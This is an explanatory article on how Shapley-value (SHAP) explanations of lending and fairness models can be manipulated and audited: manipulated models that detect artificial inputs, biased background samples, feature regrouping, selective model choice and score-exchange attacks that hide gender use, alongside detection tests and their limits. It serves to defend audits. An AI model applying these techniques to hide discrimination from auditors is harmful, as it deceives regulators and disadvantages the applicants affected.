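$$\lVert \phi(f,x) - \phi(f',x) \rVert_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\,\sup |f - f'|$$

The left side is the square root of the summed squared changes in the attributions. The right side contains the largest difference between the two models' outputs, taken over all possible inputs for an interventional value function, or over inputs that can occur in the population for a conditional one.

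A coalition's value is an average of model outputs, so if two models never differ by more than ε on the inputs being averaged, their coalition values can't differ by more than ε either. A marginal contribution is the difference between two coalition values, so it can change by at most 2ε. A Shapley value is a weighted average of marginal contributions, so it can also change by at most 2ε. Over *d* features, the Euclidean distance between the two models' Shapley values is therefore at most 2√*d* × ε.

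The honest and manipulated lenders in the previous section agree on real people and differ by 60 points on the mixtures. If those mixtures never occur in the population, the conditional bound is zero and both models must have the same explanation. The interventional bound is 2√2 × 60, or about 170. The explanation actually moved by about 85, since the value for gender went from −60 to 0 and the value for repayments went from 0 to −60.

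The conditional guarantee is weaker when unusual combinations of features are rare but possible. If features are normally distributed, every combination can occur, so both bounds cover the same inputs. Taufiq and colleagues proved that conditional values can change by any amount if the model can change without limit in a region containing even a small part of the population. This is compatible with the result of Lin and colleagues because their bound counts every possible person, however unusual.

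Real scores usually have limits, which makes another of their results more useful to an auditor. Suppose two models differ by at most ε within some region, and no output exceeds *B* in absolute size. If a share *Q* of the inputs used for a coalition lies in the region, then

$$|v_f(S) - v_{f'}(S)| \le \varepsilon Q + 2B(1-Q)$$

Suppose the models agree throughout the region, their outputs lie between −1 and 1, and 95% of the inputs fall inside the region. Then the coalition's value can change by at most 0.1. So an imperfect method of generating inputs can still offer some protection, as long as *Q* is high for every coalition.

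If the input changes from *x* to *x*′, the corresponding bound with interventional values is 2√*d* × *L* × ‖*x* − *x*′‖, where *L* is the fastest rate at which the model's output can change. With conditional values, *L* + 2*BM* replaces *L*, where *M* is an upper limit on how quickly the distribution of the missing features can shift as the known ones change. *M* is zero for independent features. For two normal features with a correlation of 0.85, Lin and colleagues' formula gives an *M* of about 1.24. If *L* and *B* are both 1, the factor then rises from 1 to about 3.5. Conditional explanations may thus be less stable under small changes to an applicant's record, even though they are harder to manipulate through the model.

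These are worst-case bounds, which the researchers consider overly conservative in many cases. Calculating *L* for a realistic neural network also takes a lot of computation, and an auditor can't calculate the bound on model changes without the honest version of the company's model. The bounds explain why realistic inputs help, but they don't certify a particular audit. They also assume that the auditor can calculate the conditional values correctly, which is difficult.

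### Estimating conditional values

The most direct estimate averages the model's outputs over people in the data who match the applicant exactly on the known features. Frye and colleagues could do this with records of ten yes-or-no answers about drug use. The method fails with continuous features. If nobody else has the applicant's exact income, age or debt, she is her own only match, and every coalition except the empty one has a value equal to her score. The first feature added therefore receives the whole difference between her score and the average. Each feature comes first equally often across the possible orderings, so all features get the same attribution.

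Path-dependent TreeSHAP is the variant meant to estimate conditional values, but on the ten-question data its results roughly followed the interventional values.

For larger data sets, Frye and colleagues developed two estimators. The generative one learns to produce plausible values for the missing features, using a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses records and reconstructs them. The surrogate one instead trains a second model to predict the audited model's output from records with the missing features masked. That model's prediction for a coalition is the coalition's estimated value.

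To compare the estimators, the researchers used each one to estimate the value of a coalition of a real record's features, then squared the difference between that estimate and the audited model's output for the record. They averaged these squared differences over many records and coalitions. A lower average is better, but it can't reach zero because incomplete records don't determine the output.

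| Data set | Interventional filling | Generative estimator | Surrogate estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone (shellfish) measurements | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

On the drug data, exact matching gave the lowest possible error, 0.0436, and the surrogate came close to it. The surrogate needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative estimator. But an auditor has to train a new surrogate for every model, and can reuse one generative model across many audits of models that use the same data.

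The surrogate also helps in an audit because the company's model only has to score complete, real records, so it never receives an input it could detect as artificial. The surrogate doesn't have to score mixtures either, unlike an imitation explained with ordinary SHAP.

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that a surrogate with the lowest possible error on its training data reproduces the exact-matching estimate, including its failure with unique records. A very flexible surrogate can approach that estimate as it fits the data more closely. Strong regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training data, may prevent this, but the auditor then has to decide how much to use.

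A low error is also weak evidence that the surrogate hasn't been manipulated. In a test on census data, Yeh and colleagues altered a surrogate so that the attribution for sex fell by more than half, but the surrogate's error on held-out records only went from 0.0278 to 0.0277. The auditor should therefore train the surrogate independently instead of accepting one from the company.

### Knockoffs

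Blesch and colleagues avoid estimating a separate distribution for every coalition by giving each person a synthetic counterpart, called a knockoff. If *X* is a person's record and *X̃* the knockoff, swapping any set of features between them must leave their joint distribution unchanged:

$$(X, \tilde X)_{\text{swap}(S)} \overset{d}{=} (X, \tilde X)$$

The knockoff must also contain no information about the outcome beyond what is in the original features. A generator can meet this condition by not using the outcome to create the knockoff.

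The method values a coalition by keeping the applicant's known features and taking the missing ones from her knockoff. Because of the swapping property, these combinations have the same distribution across the population as real records. The auditor can generate the knockoffs once and reuse them for every coalition.

Several methods can produce knockoffs. Gaussian knockoffs assume that the features follow a joint normal distribution, whose averages and correlations the auditor estimates from the data. Sequential knockoffs can handle both numerical and categorical features. To generate them, the auditor takes one feature at a time, predicts it by regression from the other features and the knockoffs already drawn, and samples a new value around that prediction. Every method must estimate the real distribution well enough for the swapping property to hold at least approximately.

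In the German Credit experiment, Blesch and colleagues drew ten sequential knockoffs for each of 99 test applicants. Ordinary SHAP ranked the loan rate, the manipulated model's harmless feature, first, but SHAP with knockoffs ranked gender first for most applicants.

They repeated the comparison with SAGE, a method that uses Shapley values to measure how much each feature contributes to a model's overall accuracy. They simulated 1,000 records with four equally correlated features and ran the experiment 500 times. With ordinary sampling, the manipulation hid the sensitive feature when the correlation was 0.5 or higher. With knockoffs, the sensitive feature ranked first at every correlation level.

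Another test simulated a company that expects knockoffs and prepares its manipulated model to recognise them. The explanation exposed the model when it continued to decide real cases by gender, and looked harmless only when the model was also applying the harmless rule to many real applicants. The test covered only one data set and one way of recognising artificial inputs.

A knockoff generator uses the applicant's whole record, including the features that the coalition treats as missing, so the replacement values stay too close to hers. Blesch and colleagues call this information leakage and expect it to make the attributions smaller. In the example with income and savings, a standard Gaussian knockoff of an applicant with 2 on both features has an average income of about 1.68. Income then receives only 0.32, compared with 2 under the interventional value function. Savings still receive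 0, because the knockoff values don't depend on which features are known.

This shrinkage matters most when the protected feature can be inferred from other columns. If those columns determine gender exactly, the knockoff must repeat the applicant's own gender, because any other value would create an impossible record. The gender attribution is then zero, even if the model uses only the gender column. Before relying on a small attribution, an auditor should check how often the knockoffs differ from the originals in gender.

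### Generated people and close neighbours

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, keep the usual calculation and improve the background data. In their example, SHAP treats the price of a large house as missing and may fill in the price of a small one, a combination that is easy to recognise as artificial. Their version generates background examples close to the house being explained, most of them large and expensive, and takes the missing price from those. In a later article they call the approach focused sampling.

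The experiments tested three generators: a variational autoencoder, a network of overlapping normal distributions and a set of random decision trees. The network of normal distributions can't generate examples around a particular record, so it produced background data for the whole population.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also gave the manipulated models the same generators, so the models could prepare for the new inputs. They report that the new inputs made both SHAP and LIME more robust, but the most robust method they tested was IME, an older way of estimating Shapley values that replaces features with values from existing records. Using a generator assumes that it has learned how the features depend on each other. Blesch and colleagues point out that this approach has no theoretical guarantee and may fail when the generator fits poorly.

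Neighbourhood SHAP uses existing background people but gives more weight to those who resemble the applicant. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, calculate the weight of background person *i* from the distance *D* between that person's values and the applicant's on the missing features:

$$w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x_{\bar S}, x^{(i)}_{\bar S})^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

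The value of a coalition is then the weighted average of the model's outputs. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. With a very large bandwidth, the method becomes ordinary KernelSHAP. With a very small one, the applicant is compared with people almost identical to her, so all attributions approach zero.

The auditor can change the bandwidth without querying the model again, because this changes only the weights. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths. They report better resistance to manipulated models, but the estimates vary more where data are sparse, and the result depends on how distance is measured. The auditor still queries the company's model on distant mixtures, but gives its answers little weight.

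The method suits continuous features better than a protected feature with two values. In the earlier example, a lender gives men 80 points and women 20, and half the population is female. An ordinary explanation attributes −30 points to a woman's gender. If the data code gender as 0 or 1, the bandwidth is 0.5 and people are otherwise alike, each man has about 0.018 times the weight of a woman. The neighbourhood average is therefore about 21, and gender receives only about −1. An all-female background would cause almost the same distortion.

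### Discounting or excluding unlikely inputs

Yeh and colleagues proposed multiplying each output by the probability density of the input, *p*, which is low for unusual combinations. With a single reference person *x*′, the value function is

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

If the change in the model's output at each input, multiplied by the density there, never exceeds ε, no coalition's value can change by more than ε. For example, if ε is 0.01, the output can change by up to 1 point at an input with a density of 0.01, but by only 0.01 points at an input with a density of 1.

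In their census experiment, an altered model made the same prediction as the original for over 99% of the test records. The attribution for sex became negative with interventional values, fell by more than half with estimated conditional values, and fell only slightly with density-weighted values. Conditional values did worse here than in Frye and colleagues' experiment on similar data, which shows that resistance to manipulation depends on the alteration and the estimator as well as on the formula.

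The density must also be estimated, which Yeh and colleagues did by training a classifier to separate real records from generated noise. In an experiment with photographs, the classifier took 74 seconds to train, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate.

More seriously, the attributions now explain the model's score multiplied by the density, rather than the score itself. Even a model that gives everyone 50 points can produce nonzero attributions, because records with some feature values are more common than others. Taufiq and colleagues constructed a model that takes two independent, normally distributed features but uses only the first. Multiplying its output by the density cancels the first feature completely, so the unused second feature receives all the credit. An auditor could not safely report such an attribution as the contribution of gender to a decision.

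The method of Taufiq and colleagues, ManifoldShap, uses the density only to decide which inputs to include. It defines a region *Z* of realistic inputs and averages the model's outputs over the mixtures that fall inside it:

$$v_Z(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,\mathbf{1}_Z\bigr]}{P\bigl((x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\bigr)}$$

Here **1**_*Z* is 1 for a mixture inside the region and 0 for one outside. This formula assumes the model's inputs can be set independently of each other; the general definition also allows for causal links between features. Unlike CAD-Defend, ManifoldShap excludes inputs without using the model's outputs for them. The attributions sum to the applicant's score minus the average score inside the region.

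If two models differ by at most ε inside *Z*, their coalition values also differ by at most ε, however much the models differ outside it. Taufiq and colleagues also proved that no value function of this general type with the same protection samples from distributions closer to the interventional ones than theirs does. The auditor can define *Z* as all inputs above a certain density, or as the smallest such region that contains, say, 99.9% of the population. A larger region brings the result closer to ordinary interventional values but makes manipulation easier.

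With two features at a correlation of 0.85, ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature first for 4% of the points, and interventional values never did. Altering the model where real data are very rare raised the figure to about 10% for ManifoldShap and more than 50% for interventional values. ManifoldShap's errors on the unaltered model arise because excluding unrealistic combinations makes the features dependent on each other again. An unused feature is certain to receive zero only if the region of allowed inputs restricts each feature separately, and a region that follows correlated data does not.

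Taufiq and colleagues tested manipulated models on COMPAS and on Communities and Crime, with two added columns that correlated with race. Interventional, conditional and density-weighted values all ranked one of the added columns first more often than they ranked race first. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most of the 500 records in each test and never ranked an added column first. But the tests favoured ManifoldShap because the models changed their rule exactly at the edge of the region it used. An auditor would have to estimate that region without knowing where the company's model changes its rule, and ManifoldShap does not protect against changes inside the region.

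An auditor with the resources should calculate both interventional and conditional values, but a difference between them doesn't prove manipulation. The honest lender whose model ignores gender has an interventional gender value of 0 and a conditional gender value of −5. A lender whose model uses gender, but hides this when given mixtures, can produce similar values. CAD-Detect may help to distinguish the two lenders, since the honest model applies the same rule to mixtures and to real people. If the company supplies a biased selection of records, the surrogate, the knockoffs and the region *Z* will all reproduce that bias.

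## Testing whether the reference data or feature coding was chosen to mislead

The explanation of an unmanipulated model can still be misleading if an interested party chooses the background data. Neither CAD-Detect nor realistic inputs protect against this, so the auditor has to test how the background data was chosen.

### Dividing a gap between two groups

The auditor in the opening section averages each feature's attributions over all pairs of people from two groups. Laberge and colleagues call this average a global Shapley value. For people *x* from the group under explanation, called the foreground *F*, and people *z* from the comparison group *B*, it is

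$$\Phi_i(f, F, B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim F,\; z \sim B}\bigl[\phi_i(f, x, z)\bigr]$$

For each pair, efficiency makes the Shapley values sum to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*z*). Averaging both sides over all pairs proves that the global values sum to the gap between the groups:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \Phi_i(f, F, B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim F}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim B}[f(z)]$$

Suppose a lender gives 60 points to every man and to every woman with a long job history, but only 20 to women with a short one. Half the people of each gender have long histories, so women average 40 points and men 60. The gender attributions for the four kinds of pair are:

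| Woman under explanation | Compared with a man with a short history | Compared with a man with a long history |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | −40 | −20 |
| Long history | −20 | 0 |

When a woman with a short job history is compared with a man with a long one, changing only his gender or only his job history leaves the score at 60. Changing both lowers it to 20, and the 40-point loss is split equally between the two features. Across all four kinds of pair, the average attribution is −20 for gender and 0 for job history, so gender accounts for the whole gap.

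Gender's average attribution is −30 when the background contains only men with short job histories and −10 when it contains only men with long ones. If the company supplies only men with long histories, gender receives −10 and job history receives the other −10. Every man scores 60, so the gap is still 20 points and the outputs for the supplied men exactly match those for all men.

A margin of error does not reveal the problem. With random samples of *M* people from each group, the 95% margin for a global Shapley value is about

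$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_B^2}{M}}$$

Here σ²_F measures how much the attribution varies from one foreground person to another, after averaging over the background, and σ²_B does the same for the background. (Laberge and colleagues print half this margin, which does not follow from the theorem they cite.) Both variances are 100 in the example, so samples of 200 give a margin of about 2 points. A random sample would almost never move gender's attribution from −20 to −10. But the formula assumes random sampling and cannot test for it, so an auditor who applies it to the selected men gets −10 plus or minus 1.4, which looks even more precise.

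### Comparing outputs with the full list

The auditor already has the model's outputs for everyone in the dataset. In Laberge and colleagues' test, the auditor therefore runs the model on the supplied records and checks whether the results could plausibly be a random sample of those outputs.

The Wald test takes the difference between the sample's average output and the full list's average, and divides it by the amount that the averages of random samples of that size typically vary. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.20, the average of a random sample of 200 typically varies by about 0.014.

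A sample can have the right average and still contain too many middling scores and too few extreme ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect such differences. The auditor draws a random sample from the full list of outputs and, as in CAD-Detect, plots cumulative curves for this sample and the company's. The test statistic is the largest vertical distance between the curves.

Each test produces a p-value, which is the probability that a random sample would differ by at least as much as the company's did. Running two tests on each of two groups gives an honest company four chances to fail by bad luck. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the auditor applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the four tests, and flags the company only if at least one p-value falls below 1.25%.

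In the numerical example, the Wald test now flags a difference in the average only if it exceeds about 0.035. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is more lenient. It flags two samples of 200 only if their curves differ by at least about 16 percentage points, by the usual large-sample approximation. If the auditor compared the company's sample with the full list instead of another sample of 200, the threshold would fall to about 11 points when the list is long.

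An auditor can check the false-alarm rate without the company's help by drawing random samples from the list of outputs and running the tests on them. When Laberge and colleagues did this 1,000 times per case, the tests wrongly flagged between 3.8% and 5.0% of the samples, depending on the dataset and type of model. The auditor therefore knows before the audit begins what false-alarm rate to expect at the 5% level, which is not true of the threshold for CAD-Detect.

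### What the tests missed

The protected features in the experiments were race in COMPAS, gender in Adult Income (1994 census data), age in Marketing (customers of a Portuguese bank), and the white share of the population in Communities and Crime. In 46 trials, a simulated company supplied samples of 200 people and chose the background group to reduce the protected feature's attribution.

The median reduction was about 90% on COMPAS and Marketing, and about 50% on Adult Income and Communities and Crime. In one Adult Income trial, gender had the most negative attribution before the selection and the sixth most negative afterwards. Laberge and colleagues report that the audit consistently failed to detect the selection. A test can therefore have exactly the right false-alarm rate and still miss nearly every sample chosen to mislead.

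The tests failed partly because they use only each person's score. Many different people receive the same score, and the gender attribution depends on which of them are in the background. The auditor had only outputs for the full dataset, so they could not tell that the sample contained too many people with certain features.

The company also knew the test and had the full list of outputs, so it could run the auditor's calculation in advance and submit only a selection that was likely to pass. Assuming a well-prepared company is right for a published audit procedure, but the results don't show how the tests would perform against a careless one.

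Auditors may be able to make misleading reference data harder to select by examining related features together. In the Adult Income dataset, marital status and family relationship also carry information about gender. In preliminary tests on a few models, Laberge and colleagues tried to reduce the attributions of all three features at once. Two shrank considerably, while the third stayed about the same or became slightly more negative.

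### Altered records are easier to catch

*Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2022) describes an earlier manipulation that replaces some feature values in the background data instead of selecting among existing records. The model stays unchanged. The method does not keep the altered data close to the original or preserve the correlations between features, so some of the altered records describe unrealistic people.

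Laberge and colleagues also applied their output tests to this manipulation. On Marketing and on Communities and Crime, the tests soon flagged the altered data. The researchers suspect this is because these datasets have many features (20 and 98), and it is hard to alter so many values without producing unusual model outputs. On Adult Income, the tests flagged the data less often, but the manipulation reduced gender's attribution by at most about 15%. On all three datasets, the tests either caught the manipulation or limited its benefit, though they missed some altered samples.

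An auditor with access to the original dataset can more simply look up each reference record in it. This can expose altered records, which usually match nobody in the dataset, but not a biased selection of real records.

### Letting the auditor draw the sample

The most direct remedy is for the auditor to choose whose records the company supplies. The full list of outputs already gives each person a position, so the auditor can pick 200 positions at random and request the records for them. The company reveals no more records than it would have anyway. The auditor can then check that the model's output for each record matches the one listed at its position.

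The company could still substitute records and pass this check. In the example every man scores 60, so the company could replace a man who has a short history with one who has a long history, and the output would match. If the company commits to the full records before the auditor draws the positions, it can't make this substitution.

If the company must select the sample, someone with access to the full data can compare both the sample's inputs and its outputs with that data. In the example, comparing job histories would show that half the men are missing. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) examined such tests in an audit where the company supplies a sample, the auditor calculates a fairness measure from it, and a supervisory authority compares the sample with the complete dataset.

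The authority uses seven tests. One is a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the model's decisions. The other six measure the distance between the sample and the full data. Some use only the decisions and the protected feature, and others also use the remaining features. To decide whether a distance is suspiciously large, the authority draws many random samples of the same size and calculates their distances from the full data. It flags the company's sample if that sample is farther from the full data than 95% of the random samples are.

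Lafargue and colleagues measured fairness by the disparate impact ratio, which is the lower of the two groups' approval rates divided by the higher. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a common legal rule of thumb requires at least 0.8. They looked for the highest ratio a company could present without failing any of the seven tests, assuming it knew all of them. They used the Adult Income data, five datasets about the US population and one of simulated bank-account fraud. The sample contained 10% or 20% of the available records, which numbered 5,000 for Adult Income and 20,000 for each of the others.

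| Dataset | Ratio in the full data | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No undetected increase |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank-account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

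Doubling the sample reduced how much the company could hide on every dataset, but on three the company could still present a ratio of about 0.8. On two of these, the true ratio was fairly close to the legal threshold. In the fraud data, only about 1% of records are positive cases, so the ratio in a sample of 2,000 depends on very few people, and swapping a few of them can change the ratio a lot.

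The tests worked best in combination. One of the distance measures becomes infinite when the sample contains a combination of values that never occurs in the full data, so it readily detects invented people. The other measures are more useful for detecting real people selected to mislead. But each of the seven tests ran at the 5% level, so together they could flag a random sample up to 35% of the time. A Bonferroni correction would wrongly flag fewer honest companies but miss more selected samples.

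These results concern approval rates, and neither Lafargue and colleagues nor Laberge and colleagues ran the seven tests on samples chosen to reduce a Shapley value. The closest evidence comes from a 2020 sampling technique that Laberge and colleagues later adapted for Shapley values. On Adult Income, only 5 of 10,000 samples from the original technique passed all seven tests. This is encouraging, but its designers aimed for perfectly equal outcomes and did not design it to pass these tests.

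Recalculating the explanation with several backgrounds helps only if they come from different sources. Any selection from the company's long-history men would again give gender −10, and the agreement could falsely reassure the auditor. The auditor could instead add records from a public survey, or ask how the attribution changes with each kind of background person. Even one background man with a short history would show that the gender attribution can also be −30. The auditor would then know that the choice of background matters, but not which men the company left out.

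### Feature coding

A company can also change an explanation by grouping feature values, without selecting people or inventing data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* opens with four loan applicants aged 30, 40, 40 and 50, and two age groups, under 50 and 50 or over. If a model adds one point per year of age and uses nothing else, the youngest applicant's age attribution is −10 relative to all four applicants, whose average age is 40.

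If the explanation replaces each age with the median of its group, the three younger applicants' ages all become 40, and the average age rises to 42.5. The youngest applicant's age attribution shrinks to −2.5 because the explanation uses 40 as her age, while the model still scores her using her actual age of 30.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, showed that this holds for every model under KernelSHAP. Let *q* be the rule that replaces a value with its group's representative, and *B* the background data. Then

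$$\text{SHAP}(f \circ q,\; x,\; B) = \text{SHAP}(f,\; q(x),\; q(B))$$

The left side is the explanation of a version of the model that groups ages before scoring. The right side is the explanation of the original model when the ages of the person being explained and the background people have already been grouped. The two are equal because the age in each mixture comes from either the person being explained or a background person, and grouping it before or after mixing gives the same result.

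The auditor can check whether the average background output plus all the attributions equals the model's output for the real applicant. If the company grouped the values only for the explanation, the total instead equals the output for the altered applicant, which in the example is 40, while the model's actual score is 30. The auditor needs the original records to make this comparison, but in the audit the 2025 study describes, the company hands over data it has already processed.

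Grouping a feature's values may change a model's predictions only slightly. Patel grouped ages in the Adult Income dataset in six ways and explained a fixed random forest's predictions for 120 people. The median change in predicted probability was at most 0.0052, so rounding to two decimal places could conceal it. Yet in all six groupings, the median change in the age attribution was 2.4 to 59 times the usual random variation between repeated SHAP runs. The ranking of features hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same.

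The 2025 study found larger changes in rank. It used Virginia census data on 46,144 people to predict income and on 25,524 people to predict public health coverage. For one person, replacing exact ages with 12 groups moved age from first to fifth place without changing the model. When the researchers chose the age groups specifically to lower age's rank, the attributions still pointed to the model's original decision for at least 88% of people. Merging the White and Black categories reduced the importance of race for health coverage to nearly zero, and at least 98% of explanations still pointed to the original decision.

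Patel used ordinary groupings and did not search for ones that would lower age's rank, which may explain part of the difference. His preprint covers one model and one dataset, so it is weak evidence that rankings are generally safe. It does suggest an auditor should compare the sizes of attributions as well as their order.

The 2025 study also retrained models on grouped data. Age then moved by as many as 20 positions in the importance ranking, and it often fell by three to five positions where it had been the most important feature. The smaller attribution may be accurate, because a model that receives only age groups cannot distinguish between ages within a group. The auditor can check which version the company uses by submitting two records that differ only in age, with both ages in the same group. If the scores differ, the live model uses exact ages.

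### Choosing among equally accurate models

A company can also train many models and submit the one with the most convenient explanation. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only those that give the result they want. Every number in the explanation can be correct for the chosen model, but the company doesn't mention that other equally accurate models depend much more on the protected feature.

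The researchers compared automatically generated models with a standard random forest on 23 datasets to see whether the forest's most important feature would still rank among the top three in more accurate models. On about a third of the datasets, they found no model within the hour they allowed that was both more accurate and ranked the feature below the top three. On a similar number, nearly all the more accurate models ranked it below the top three. In heart disease data, some of the more accurate models reversed the apparent effect of height.

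Sharma and colleagues then took the four most important features in each dataset and searched, for each feature, for an accurate model that gave it a low attribution. They found no suitable model for 20 of the 92 features. In simulations, the result depended on whether other features contained the same information. A model can replace income with savings if the two are closely related, but it loses accuracy if it drops a feature that no other feature can replace. They conclude that if all features were independent, nobody could change the attributions this way without losing accuracy.

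A protected feature is often easy to replace with related columns, so a low attribution for gender may mean that the model now uses gender indirectly instead of directly. The auditor should compare the chosen model's gap in outcomes between genders with the gaps of the rejected models. If the gap has hardly changed, the company has mainly moved the attribution to other features.

To detect selective reporting, Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer train many plausible models on the same data and plot a histogram of their attributions. A reported value far in the tail would be consistent with selection. They illustrate the method but do not measure how often it would catch a dishonest company or wrongly flag an honest one. The histogram also depends on which models the reviewer considers plausible. And if a company looked for a model that depended less on gender to treat women more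 fairly, its reported value would fall in the same tail.

### What the company would have to disclose

The necessary information differs for each choice, and a complete record of one tells the auditor little about the others.

| Possible manipulation | Disclosure that would reveal it | What the auditor would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting background people | All eligible records and the procedure for drawing the sample | Groups of people that are too common or too rare in the sample |
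| Altering background people | The original records | Supplied people who match nobody in the original data |
| Changing the feature coding | Original values, the coding rule and the list of columns that belong to each feature | Attributions that do not add up to the score of the original record |
| Choosing a convenient model | Every model tried, with its accuracy, attributions and outcome gap, and the rule for choosing one | Equally accurate models that depend more on the protected feature |

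The 2025 study of feature coding recommends that audits cover data preparation as well as the finished model, but offers no technical defence. Sharma and colleagues suggest comparing the company's code with its written description and with normal practice in the field. They also recommend registering an analysis plan in advance. To be useful, the plan would need to specify the permitted models and settings in detail, since a promise to use "a suitable tree-based model" would still allow thousands of choices.

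## Why averaging can hide scores exchanged between people

Someone can mislead an audit by reassigning a model's scores after the model has produced them, even if the model is honest, the reference sample is fair and the feature coding is fully disclosed. *A Simple Scoring Function to Fool SHAP* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2023) describes a rule for reassigning scores that can be added to any scoring model without access to the data behind it. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2024) offers a proof that Shapley values cannot detect such exchanges and tests several versions on real data.

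The manipulations in the earlier sections require control over the model, the data or how the features are prepared, but exchanging scores requires only the scores, each person's protected feature and knowledge of which end of the scale is better. Yuan and Dasgupta therefore consider an intermediary, such as a company that hosts another firm's model. The model may not use gender at all. They compare the intermediary to a manager who swaps bonuses between male and female employees even though the women contributed more.

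### Four people, two exchanges

Suppose a model scores two women and two men for a university place without using their gender. Wherever a woman ranks directly above a man, an intermediary then swaps their scores.

| | Original score | Score after the exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| First woman | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| First man | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Second woman | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Second man | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average of all four | 0.70 | 0.70 |
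| Average of the women | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Average of the men | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The list still contains the same four numbers, so its average, spread, and highest and lowest scores are unchanged. But the women used to lead by 0.10 and now trail by 0.10. If the university accepts everyone scoring at least 0.6, it would have taken two women and one man before the exchange, and would take two men and one woman after it.

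The exchanges don't always affect the decision. If there is only one place to fill, the first exchange gives it to the first man instead of the first woman, but the second exchange doesn't change who gets it. Yuan and Dasgupta acknowledge that altering low scores doesn't affect a decision that depends only on high ones.

An auditor who compares the two groups will see that men score higher. Without the original scores, the auditor can't tell whether someone exchanged scores between people or the men had better qualifications. Shapley values are meant to distinguish these two cases.

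### The derivation

Take any coalition *S* that does not include gender. If the model gives the coalition's *N* mixtures the scores *y*₁ to *y*_N, the value of the coalition is their average:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k$$

Now suppose someone reassigns the scores among the mixtures according to gender, so that mixture *k* receives *y*′ₖ. The new list contains the same numbers in a different order, so it has the same sum. If gender has no effect other than deciding who receives which score, its marginal contribution is

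$$v(S \cup \{\text{gender}\}) - v(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y'_k - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k = 0$$

This holds for every coalition, so gender's Shapley value is exactly 0.

In Yuan and Dasgupta's formula, the exchange happens at the step where gender joins the coalition. In the usual interventional calculation, it happens before that step. While gender is missing, the mixtures include both women and men, and the rule reassigns their scores. Once gender is known, every mixture has the applicant's gender, and the rule changes nothing in a list of people of the same gender. The two averages are equal under both calculations, so the conclusion is the same.

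Using realistic inputs doesn't remove the problem, because every value function of this type averages the model's outputs over some group, and Yuan and Dasgupta point out that someone can always design an exchange of scores within that group. CAD-Detect is also unlikely to help much, since the exchange rule applies equally to artificial and real inputs.

### Which people the average covers

The proof works only if the auditor averages the scores of the same people whose scores were exchanged, so "cannot detect" overstates the result. In the example, the exchanges don't change the average for all four people, but they lower the average for the two women from 0.75 to 0.65.

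This changes some Shapley calculations. Suppose the auditor uses a conditional value function and calculates it from the scores that the four people actually received. With the original scores, knowing only that the applicant is a woman would have raised her expected score from 0.70 to 0.75, but after the exchanges it lowers it to 0.65. Gender's contribution when it joins first therefore changes from +0.05 to −0.05. The auditor still couldn't conclude that someone had exchanged scores, because a model can produce −0.05 without any exchanges if the women have weaker qualifications.

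The auditor would get a different answer by sending the two women to the intermediary on their own. With no men in the list, no scores are exchanged, and the women's average is 0.75 again. The women's features are the same in both cases, but their scores depend on who else is in the list.

The Shapley calculation was designed for a model that gives each set of features one score. Here the first woman has two scores, 0.9 when she is scored alone and 0.8 when she is scored with the men. Rankings have a similar problem even when everyone is honest, because a person's position depends on the others. Fonseca, Akhynko and colleagues, who developed a Shapley-based method for rankings called ShaRP, argue that SHAP and other explanation methods for classification and regression are insufficient for ranking tasks.

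### The attribution for one person

In an ordinary SHAP explanation, the value of the full coalition is one person's score, not an average over different people. If the auditor explains the score that the first woman actually received, efficiency requires the attributions to add up to 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, instead of the original 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Because the background average has not changed, the attributions of one or more features must change so that the total falls by 0.1.

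Yuan and Dasgupta work out which feature this is for a linear model under linear SHAP. The exchange changes neither the model's weights nor anyone's qualifications, so the attributions of the qualifications stay the same and gender must absorb the whole difference:

$$\phi_{\text{gender}}(x) = f'(x) - f(x)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the applicant's original score and *f*′(*x*) is the score after the exchange. In the example, gender receives −0.1 for each woman and +0.1 for each man. This formula is compatible with the paper's proof that gender always receives zero, because the proof concerns an average over the whole group and the formula concerns one member of it.

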